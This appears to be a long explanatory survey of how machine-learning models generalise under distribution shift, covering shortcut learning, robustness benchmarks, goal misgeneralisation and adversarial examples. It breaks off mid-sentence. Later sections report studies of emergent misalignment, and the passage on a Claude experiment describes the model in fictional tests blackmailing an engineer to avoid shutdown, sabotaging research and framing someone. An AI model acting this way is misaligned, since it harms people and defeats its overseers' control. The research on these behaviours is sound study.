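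Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed such trade-offs because of the models those studies compared. When they kept only the ordinary models with ten passes of retraining and plotted all ten networks together, the trade-off disappeared from their own data. They also found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets, one of which has deliberately planted misleading backgrounds. The results are a reason not to pick the model with the best ordinary test score, because on data with such a trade-off this rules out the models that would do best elsewhere. They don't show that trade-offs are common in practice, and the clearest ones on Camelyon17 involve models that nobody would train for ordinary use.

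### Why CLIP did better than the line predicted

CLIP models were the first to beat the line by a wide margin on several of these test sets at once. CLIP's makers had used far more training images, a different mix of images, captions instead of category labels, a new loss function, and text prompts at test time, so it was unclear which changes were responsible. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues examined these explanations one by one in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

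Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves the model on the same line. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original web text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match these photographs with their text and another to predict their category labels. Both networks stayed close to the ImageNet line.

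They then tried the reverse, keeping a varied set of pictures and removing most of the language. A network learned from about 15 million web photographs without seeing any captions, and then learned the categories from the photographs whose captions contained a category name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. CLIP trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Changing the prompts or the loss function did not produce the gain either, so nearly all of it had to come from the mix of training images.

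This left open why the images helped. The web data might have contained the test images, or something very close to them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in its training data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there, so resemblance clearly mattered. They then removed every training image that was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet, which came to 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model on the ImageNet line with the same ordinary accuracy would have scored about 14%.

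Exposure to the general style therefore explains much more of the gain than close matches do. In the later experiment with a photographs-only training set, Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced 13 million of the photographs with drawings and other renditions, and accuracy on renditions more than doubled, to 40.8%. Sketches of cats in the training data apparently help a model recognise sketches of dogs in the test. The relative loss from leaving out renditions was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more photographs alone are unlikely to close the gap.

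The photographs-only model kept CLIP's full effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs. The filter removed only drawings and similar images, so this result does not establish true generalisation. Web photographs probably include many odd angles and cluttered rooms, and nobody has tested a model trained without such photographs.

### Do specialised training methods help?

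Researchers have also tried to improve robustness by changing the training method. They usually take images from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons, paintings and sketches, train a network on all but one domain, and test it on the one left out. Specialised methods are designed to find what the training domains have in common. CORAL, for example, penalises differences between domains in the averages and correlations of the network's internal features.

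By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, and many papers reported progress. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that these papers' comparisons were unfair because each paper used its own networks, datasets and tuning. They built a common testbed, DomainBed, and trained 45,900 networks to compare eight specialised methods with ordinary training on seven datasets. Each method got the same number of attempts to find good settings, such as the step size. The table shows average accuracy on the domain left out of training.

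| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test domain itself | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. How the settings were chosen mattered more than the method, and the best way of choosing them requires labelled images from the new domain, which the developer is not supposed to have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned the goal of generalising without data from the new domain, since someone who needs to classify cartoons can collect a small set of labelled cartoons, and there may be no good reason to expect a network trained only on photographs to manage without them.

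Most of the networks in DomainBed were pretrained on ImageNet, and developers have since moved to models pretrained on far more data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the problem does not address pretrained weights, so a supposedly unseen domain may be familiar from pretraining. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) separates the DomainBed images that fit well with what a model learned in pretraining from those that fit poorly. The specialised methods did very well on the first group and much worse on the second, where they still beat ordinary training by up to 10%. The original conclusion was therefore too pessimistic about the newer methods.

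How much pretraining helps depends on the shift. *Inside-Out*, a 2026 study of vision transformers (transformers that process images), reports average accuracies on familiar and on shifted data for networks with and without pretraining on a large version of ImageNet.

| Shift | No pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| New hospital (Camelyon17) | 93.4% → 68.6% | 97.9% → 91.7% |
| Later years (FMoW) | 54.7% → 49.7% | 61.8% → 57.5% |
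| New artistic style (PACS) | 47.7% → 20.1% | 96.6% → 67.7% |
| New camera location (Terra Incognita) | 56.5% → 22.1% | 80.7% → 34.4% |

Pretraining cut the drop in score at a new hospital from 25 points to 6. For animal photographs, it raised scores at both familiar and new camera locations but widened the gap between them from 34 points to 46. These figures are averages over many training settings, including some that adjusted only the last layer, which puts networks without pretraining at a disadvantage. That disadvantage cannot explain the result for new camera locations, where even the pretrained networks got about two thirds of the images wrong.

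### Evidence from hospitals and storms

The best-known field evidence from medicine is a 2018 study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained networks on X-rays from American hospitals and tested them on new X-rays from the same hospitals and from others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from an outside hospital. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. When pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another, identifying the hospital helps predict the diagnosis, so a network can use it as a shortcut.

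A model's ordinary test score partly predicts how well it will work at other hospitals. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) compared 44 chest X-ray models, using images from the US National Institutes of Health as the familiar data. Scores on these images had correlations of 0.79 to 0.83 with scores on three outside collections, including one from Vietnam and one from Stanford. The familiar score therefore accounts for 62% to 69% of the variation between models (the correlation squared), compared with 99.6% for ImageNetV2. A hospital choosing between two models with similar scores would learn little from those scores about which would work better on its own patients.

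Researchers can remove the most extreme events from a weather model's training data and test whether it can still forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. They trained one version on the full data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. The two versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather, but the one trained without strong storms could not accurately forecast category 5 storms.

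The model did better when strong storms from only one ocean region were removed from its training data. It then had some skill in forecasting category 5 storms there, presumably because it had been trained on similar ones elsewhere. It could apply what it had learned about strong storms to a new region, but could not forecast them after training only on weaker ones. The experiment covers one model and one type of extreme weather. It also shows how an ordinary test can miss the most important failure, since such storms are too rare to affect a global average.

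### Predicting failure without new labels

A hospital considering an X-ray classifier usually has its own X-rays but no confirmed diagnoses to test it against. Several methods estimate a model's performance there without those diagnoses, and some use no data from the new hospital.

The method of Mahbub and Biswas is of this last sort. It checks whether a model gives similar outputs for two X-rays of the same patient, compared with X-rays of different patients:

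score = 1 − (average squared difference, same patient) / (average squared difference, different patients)

If these averages are 0.05 and 0.20, the score is 0.75. A model that reacts strongly to the patient's position or the image's exposure gets a lower score. Across the 44 chest X-ray models, the ranking by this score correlated at about 0.85 with the ranking by performance on each of three outside collections. On a fourth collection, which labels only pneumonia, the correlation was 0.31, but it rose to 0.66 when the researchers computed the score for pneumonia alone. For 27 ImageNet models, scored using pairs of photographs from the same category, the correlation was 0.98 on ObjectNet.

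On the three outside collections, the new score correlated slightly less strongly with performance than the ordinary test score did (0.75 against 0.80 on the Vietnamese images, for example), though the differences were not statistically significant. The new score did add some information beyond the ordinary one, because it correlated at 0.41 to 0.51 with how far each model lay above or below the average line.

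*Inside-Out* measures how a network's output depends on its different layers. Its experiments covered twelve pairs of artistic styles, with networks trained on one style and tested on the other. Averaged over the pairs, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy in the new style, compared with 0.88 for the best-known alternative, ordinary test accuracy.

Internal measures seem to help more when the new task has different categories. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues examined 20 network designs for which the software library PyTorch offers an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. The researchers froze each network, trained a new last layer on each of nine other image collections, and checked which set of weights did better. The newer weights did better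 only 37% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Predictions based on the geometry of the activations were right 73% of the time. Networks that represented the images of each category in fewer dimensions tended to transfer worse, perhaps because they had discarded details that ImageNet's categories do not require. This test is more forgiving than the others because the last layer is trained on labelled examples of the new task.

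No score computed only from the old data can detect concept shift, which is a change in the relation between input and label. Mahbub and Biswas assume in their error bound that this relation stays fixed, and they list concept shift among the cases where their method fails. A classifier from before 2020 that labels every case of COVID-19 pneumonia as bacterial would get a high score for consistency, and only new diagnoses would reveal the mistake.

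## Experiments where the training data fit more than one rule

When a network's accuracy falls on photographs from a new source, it is hard to tell which rule the network had learned, because natural collections differ in many ways at once. Experimenters can find out by building training data that fit two known rules, then testing the network on inputs for which the rules give different answers.

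In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout. On pictures where position no longer indicated the answer, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned position instead of shape.

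Position was a shortcut here, but nothing in the data marked shape as the right rule. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The architecture matters as well: a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere in the picture, could not have used position in this way. (Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.)

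### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a popular test of this kind. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network must classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird.

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
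|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that used only the background would get 95% of these images right. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report the accuracy in the worst of the four groups as well as the average. With ordinary training, a standard image network averaged 97.3% on test images but got only 60.0% right in its worst group. The average can stay high because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so getting all of them wrong would lower the average by little more than one point.

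The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It could do this by memorising the exceptions, which does not help it classify new ones.

### Simplicity bias

When several cues predict the answer equally well, networks tend to use the simplest. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data in which each cue was enough to get every answer right. The simplest cue needed only a straight line to separate the classes, while the others needed boundaries with several pieces. Scrambling the simplest cue reduced the networks to guessing, but they still scored perfectly when all the other cues were scrambled at once, so they had ignored those cues. The result held for three architectures, and adding more of the complex cues did not change it.

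This is an extreme case, because once a network has learned a cue that predicts every training label, learning a second one cannot improve its training accuracy. In practice, shortcuts usually have exceptions, which makes it harder to predict what a network will learn.

### Underspecification

Two networks with the same design and training data can learn different rules. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks with equally good scores on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network that had already been trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives the average accuracy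 and the standard deviation between copies.

| Test images | 50 copies trained on ImageNet | 30 copies of the larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the 50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies would do better on damaged images. This is compatible with the straight line that Miller and colleagues found, because their models covered a wide range of accuracies on ordinary images. The 50 copies had nearly identical accuracy on those images, so comparing them shows only the scatter around the line.

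Models with similar scores can also have learned different rules. The 50 copies were about equally accurate on ObjectNet, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 51% of its images, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same categories.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the system had similar scores on images from the types of camera used in training, but their scores varied more on images from a new type. That test had only 287 images, but the extra variation was larger than chance would easily explain.

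Underspecification differs from cases where using a shortcut improves accuracy on held-out data. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Since the doctors may know things that the picture does not show, the most accurate classifier on held-out data has to use the ink, and a developer who picks the classifier with the highest score will always get one that relies on the shortcut. With underspecification, a network that follows the intended rule can score just as well as one that uses a shortcut, but the developer will get it only by luck or by running further tests.

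### Training for the worst group

One remedy is to change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst group:

minimise the maximum, over all groups, of (average loss in the group)

The algorithm requires a group label for every training image, such as "waterbird on land". During training, it gives more weight to groups with a high loss, so the network's updates mostly reduce the loss on those groups.

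Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO alone is not enough for large networks. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, where few of the blond people were men. Group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. A large network can fit every training image. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, so group DRO has no high-loss group to prioritise.

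They therefore kept the networks from fitting the data perfectly, either by strengthening the usual penalty on large weights (1,000 times for the portraits and 10,000 times for Waterbirds) or by stopping training early. On Waterbirds, this had opposite effects on the two methods.

| Waterbirds test accuracy | Ordinary training: average | Worst group | Group DRO: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
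| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

A network that cannot fit all its training images will misclassify some of them. Ordinary training puts these errors in the rare groups, where they raise the average loss least, and group DRO prevents this.

The method requires the developer to know the shortcut in advance, but only approximately. In the portrait task, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Accuracy in the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method used the exact labels and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty.

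### Looking for a rule that holds in every environment

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a method (IRM) that works without anyone identifying the shortcut. It uses training data from several environments, such as different countries. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies by country, while the link between cows and their shape presumably does not, so a method that keeps only stable links should discard the grass.

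They illustrate this with three quantities, where X₁ influences Y and Y influences X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance v
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance v
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y, and v is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both. The best prediction from X₂ alone is 0.952 × X₂ in the first and 0.976 × X₂ in the second, and this small difference shows that the link is unstable. A model trained in the ordinary way would still rely mainly on X₂, which is closer to Y, and would fail badly in a new environment where something else determined X₂.

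IRM looks for a representation on which the same last layer is the best possible in every environment. Solving this exactly is hard, so the practical version multiplies the network's output by a number w, fixes w at 1, and adds a penalty:

sum over environments of [error + λ × (slope of the error with respect to w)²]

A slope of zero means no small change to w would reduce the error in that environment. The constant λ sets how much stability counts compared with accuracy.

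Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, but the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy with colour reversed |
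|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM can fail on problems harder than the coloured digits. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which some features have the same relation to the label in every environment and others have a relation that varies. They proved that, when the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right rule if there are more training environments than varying features. With fewer environments, it relies on varying features even if each environment provides unlimited data. The coloured digits are an easy case by this count because they have two environments and one obvious varying feature, whereas photographs could have thousands of varying features.

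For non-linear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a network can come close to the best possible IRM score and behave almost exactly like the right rule in training. In environments that are different enough, the same network acts like an ordinary one, and its accuracy is close to zero if the varying correlations reverse. The proof shows that such networks exist, but not that training finds them. But in the DomainBed comparison, which included IRM, no method beat ordinary training by more than a point.

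### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ordinary training often does produce the right features, although both remedies are based on the assumption that it produces the wrong ones. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in the share of birds shown against matching backgrounds, and also tested them on the same kinds of birds against plain grey.

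| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the bottom row had never trained on a mismatched image, but it could recognise birds almost as well as the network in the top row. Its output was roughly the sum of a bird score and a background score, so a strong enough background score outweighed the bird score.

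The remedy therefore takes little extra training. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces its last layer and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The new layer is fitted on a small labelled set with equally many images from each group, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The starting figure is higher than the 60.0% Sagawa and colleagues reported for ordinary training, which shows how much these results depend on training settings. On the celebrity portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, about the same as with group DRO. On a language task with a similar shortcut, it rose from 65.9% to 74.7%, somewhat below group DRO's 77.7%.

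The bird features could have come from earlier training on ImageNet, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment without pretraining, on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture below. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, the networks got every image wrong in the worst group of mismatched images. A new last layer could still recover the lower picture when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but did much less well when it was a car or a truck, unless the digit had sometimes disagreed with the label in training. Simplicity bias can therefore stop a network from learning a hard feature properly, but often it only stops the network from using it.

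Networks also lose some information before the last layer. Standard classifiers tend to rely on texture, and may call a cat with the skin texture of an elephant an elephant. When texture and shape conflicted, an ImageNet network followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, likewise found that networks sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer, and got better results by fitting a new classifier to features from all layers.

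The retrained last layer also depends on the small set used to fit it. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the rare group between training and test, last-layer retraining did substantially worse on coloured digits.

### Agents that run past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a network (the agent) chooses actions, and training adjusts it so that its actions earn more reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how agents perform on levels they weren't trained on. A program generates as many levels as the experimenters want. The agent starts at the left, must get past obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the far right.

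In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the levels fit both "go to the coin" and "go to the right". When they placed the coin at random after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it acts competently but as if for a different reward. In an ordinary failure, the agent gets stuck or dies. A competent agent with the wrong goal could do more damage than an incompetent one, since it can use its skills to reach bad outcomes.

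The success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end still got the coin in 59.13% of levels when it was moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that only runs right will often touch the coin by accident, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. The original levels had varied in almost everything except the coin's position, so the number of levels mattered less than whether some of them distinguished between the two rules.

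Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. The agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese across a larger region during training helped, but the agents kept going to its usual location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases counted. Seeking yellow objects and seeking lines both fit the training data, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer intended the agent to seek lines.

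### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune language models on a small set of specialised examples, which usually fit both a narrow rule about the task and a broader rule about how to behave. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extends an experiment that the same group first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that each contained a security flaw and no warning about it. A model could learn from these examples to write insecure code, or to harm users in general.

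To separate these rules, Betley and colleagues asked eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do about boredom or a difficult husband. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans and that the user could hire a hitman, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

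Three comparisons narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. Fine-tuning on answers that comply with harmful requests did not produce it either, so the effect differs from simply removing a model's safeguards. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit requests for harm. The effect also did not appear when the experimenters kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance for teaching.

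Betley and colleagues hypothesise that the intention behind the answers matters. Secretly inserting a flaw suggests a malicious assistant in a way that supplying one on request does not. The effect does not require safety training, because it also appeared in a model that had only learned to predict text.

Other training data have similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

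Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the data. At first, a few good examples appeared to realign the models almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery came from differences in answer length. After equalising the lengths, the experimenters could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Models can therefore learn shortcuts during fine-tuning too, and some reported rates of misalignment may partly reflect them.

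A single rate also combines different kinds of bad behaviour, and may include behaviour the model had before fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes measuring eight kinds separately, before and after fine-tuning, and comparing each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

### When good behaviour spreads

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that whether a narrow set of good examples affects behaviour as widely as a narrow set of bad ones depends on the examples. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests that gave it a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. It did so in 22% of cases on average, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging a competitor's research, or framing someone for a crime.

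They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI did not take the unethical option. This only reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated new answers to such scenarios using instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training on the answers. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of 85 million tokens (pieces of text).

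Training on cases like the test improved the model's test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered many other situations.

A different set of examples did both. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer rather than acting itself. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of the 85 million, and the resulting model showed the least misaligned behaviour on the audits' overall measure.

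In another of their experiments, the content of the answers mattered a great deal, which suggests that it is not enough for training data to be unlike the test. To make the advice data, Claude had rewritten every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the conversations were just as unlike the test, but the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no such training.

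Training on documents can also work. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, none of which were aimed at the test scenarios. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers think the original problem arose because most of Claude's safety training examples were ordinary conversations, while the tests had it act on its own with access to tools such as email. They suggest that the model fell back on what it had learned from the web in these unfamiliar situations, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one scenario, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on the name.

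The audits are stronger evidence than the original test, but Anthropic designed both, and they cover a limited range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues also say they cannot fully explain why some of the methods work.

### What predicts whether training spreads

Emergent misalignment may occur because the broad rule is easier to learn than the narrow one, much as the background of an image is easier to learn than the bird in it. Pretraining has presumably given the model some notion of a malicious character, while being malicious only about code requires an exception for everything else. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) summarises a 2026 study that supports this explanation. It reports that the broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and was more stable when the experimenters perturbed it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,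 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the training schedule. None of their strong runs both fitted the training data equally well and behaved better on other questions.

The effect also varies between questions. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict how misaligned the answers to each question would be from the activations it produced before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changed activations in similar ways for the training prompts and the test questions. This suggests that the effects of training spread to inputs that the model already represents similarly to the training prompts, though a correlation does not establish the cause.

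Whether misalignment appears can also depend on how closely the test format matches the training format. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to continue number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil. The sequences often contained numbers like 666. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in Python code also made misaligned answers more common, and produced some in models that had seemed unaffected. Tests in an unfamiliar format can therefore miss a change that would show up in a format closer to the training data.

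Reading the training examples may not reveal the risk either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it generate number sequences for training a second model. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but training on the remaining sequences could still make the second model misaligned.

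## Searches for inputs that make a network fail

Researchers can also start from an input that a network gets right and search for a small change that makes it fail. If the correct answer stays the same, the altered input is called an adversarial example. An adversarial search fits the change to one network, unlike the blur and snow in ImageNet-C, which are the same for every classifier. The search can therefore find failures that random damage would almost never cause, but it does not measure how common they are.

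### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that made the network give that label. This worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

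Random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones. Accuracy was still 51% on handwritten digits with so much random noise that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%. Szegedy and colleagues say adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds.

An image altered to fool one network often fools others, which is called transfer. Images of digits altered to fool one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in a second network with half as many units per layer, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors in the second network. Some altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different images, so the failures could not all be chance results of one training run.

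### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they are too close to linear. Early explanations had attributed this vulnerability to the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adding up the results, and that every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who wants to raise the score increases each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and decreases each input with a negative weight by 0.01. Every change then adds 0.001 to the score:

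change in score = 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1

If the attacker chose the directions at random, most changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.03. With 100,000 inputs, deliberate changes would move the score by 100 and random ones by about 0.3. An image has many thousands of pixel values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect.

Deep networks are not linear, but designers favour units such as ReLU that behave linearly over wide ranges, because this makes training easier. If the explanation is right, a single step based on the local slope should be enough to fool a network:

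altered input = input + ε × sign(slope of the loss with respect to the input)

Here, ε is the size of the change to each pixel. With ε = 0.25, handwritten digits were still readable, but this step made one network misclassify 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Features that predict well but that people do not see

The linear explanation shows how small changes add up, but not whether the patterns they form are meaningful. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this by training networks on images whose labels appear wrong.

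In one experiment, researchers slightly altered every photograph in a collection until a trained network misclassified it, then gave it the network's wrong label. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be altered until the network classified it as a cat and then labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. The researchers trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

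| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same wrong label for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The bottom row is the most surprising. If every dog in training has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call normal dogs cats. The networks must have learned something else that also occurs in normal photographs.

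Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it remains correlated after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to the input. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so it rewards a faint pattern of pixels as much as a tail or ears if the pattern predicts the label equally well. Different networks tend to learn the same non-robust features, which would explain why inputs designed to fool one network often fool others.

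An explanation of a network that mentions only ears and tails will be easy to understand but unfaithful if the network also uses patterns that people cannot see. Some of these patterns may be less strange than they seem, however. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people had to guess which labels a computer had given to adversarial images. They guessed correctly at rates well above chance for most of the images.

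*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the alterations also contained faint traces of robust features, so non-robust features may not explain the whole result. In the version with random labels, these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. They are a less plausible explanation for the version with fixed labels, because the robust features there mostly point to the wrong answer.

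In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and were useless for training a new one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning failures specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features. Their experiment shows that useful non-robust features exist and that networks learn them, but not that these features explain every attack.

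### Training against the worst case

The main defence, adversarial training, replaces the loss on each training example with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

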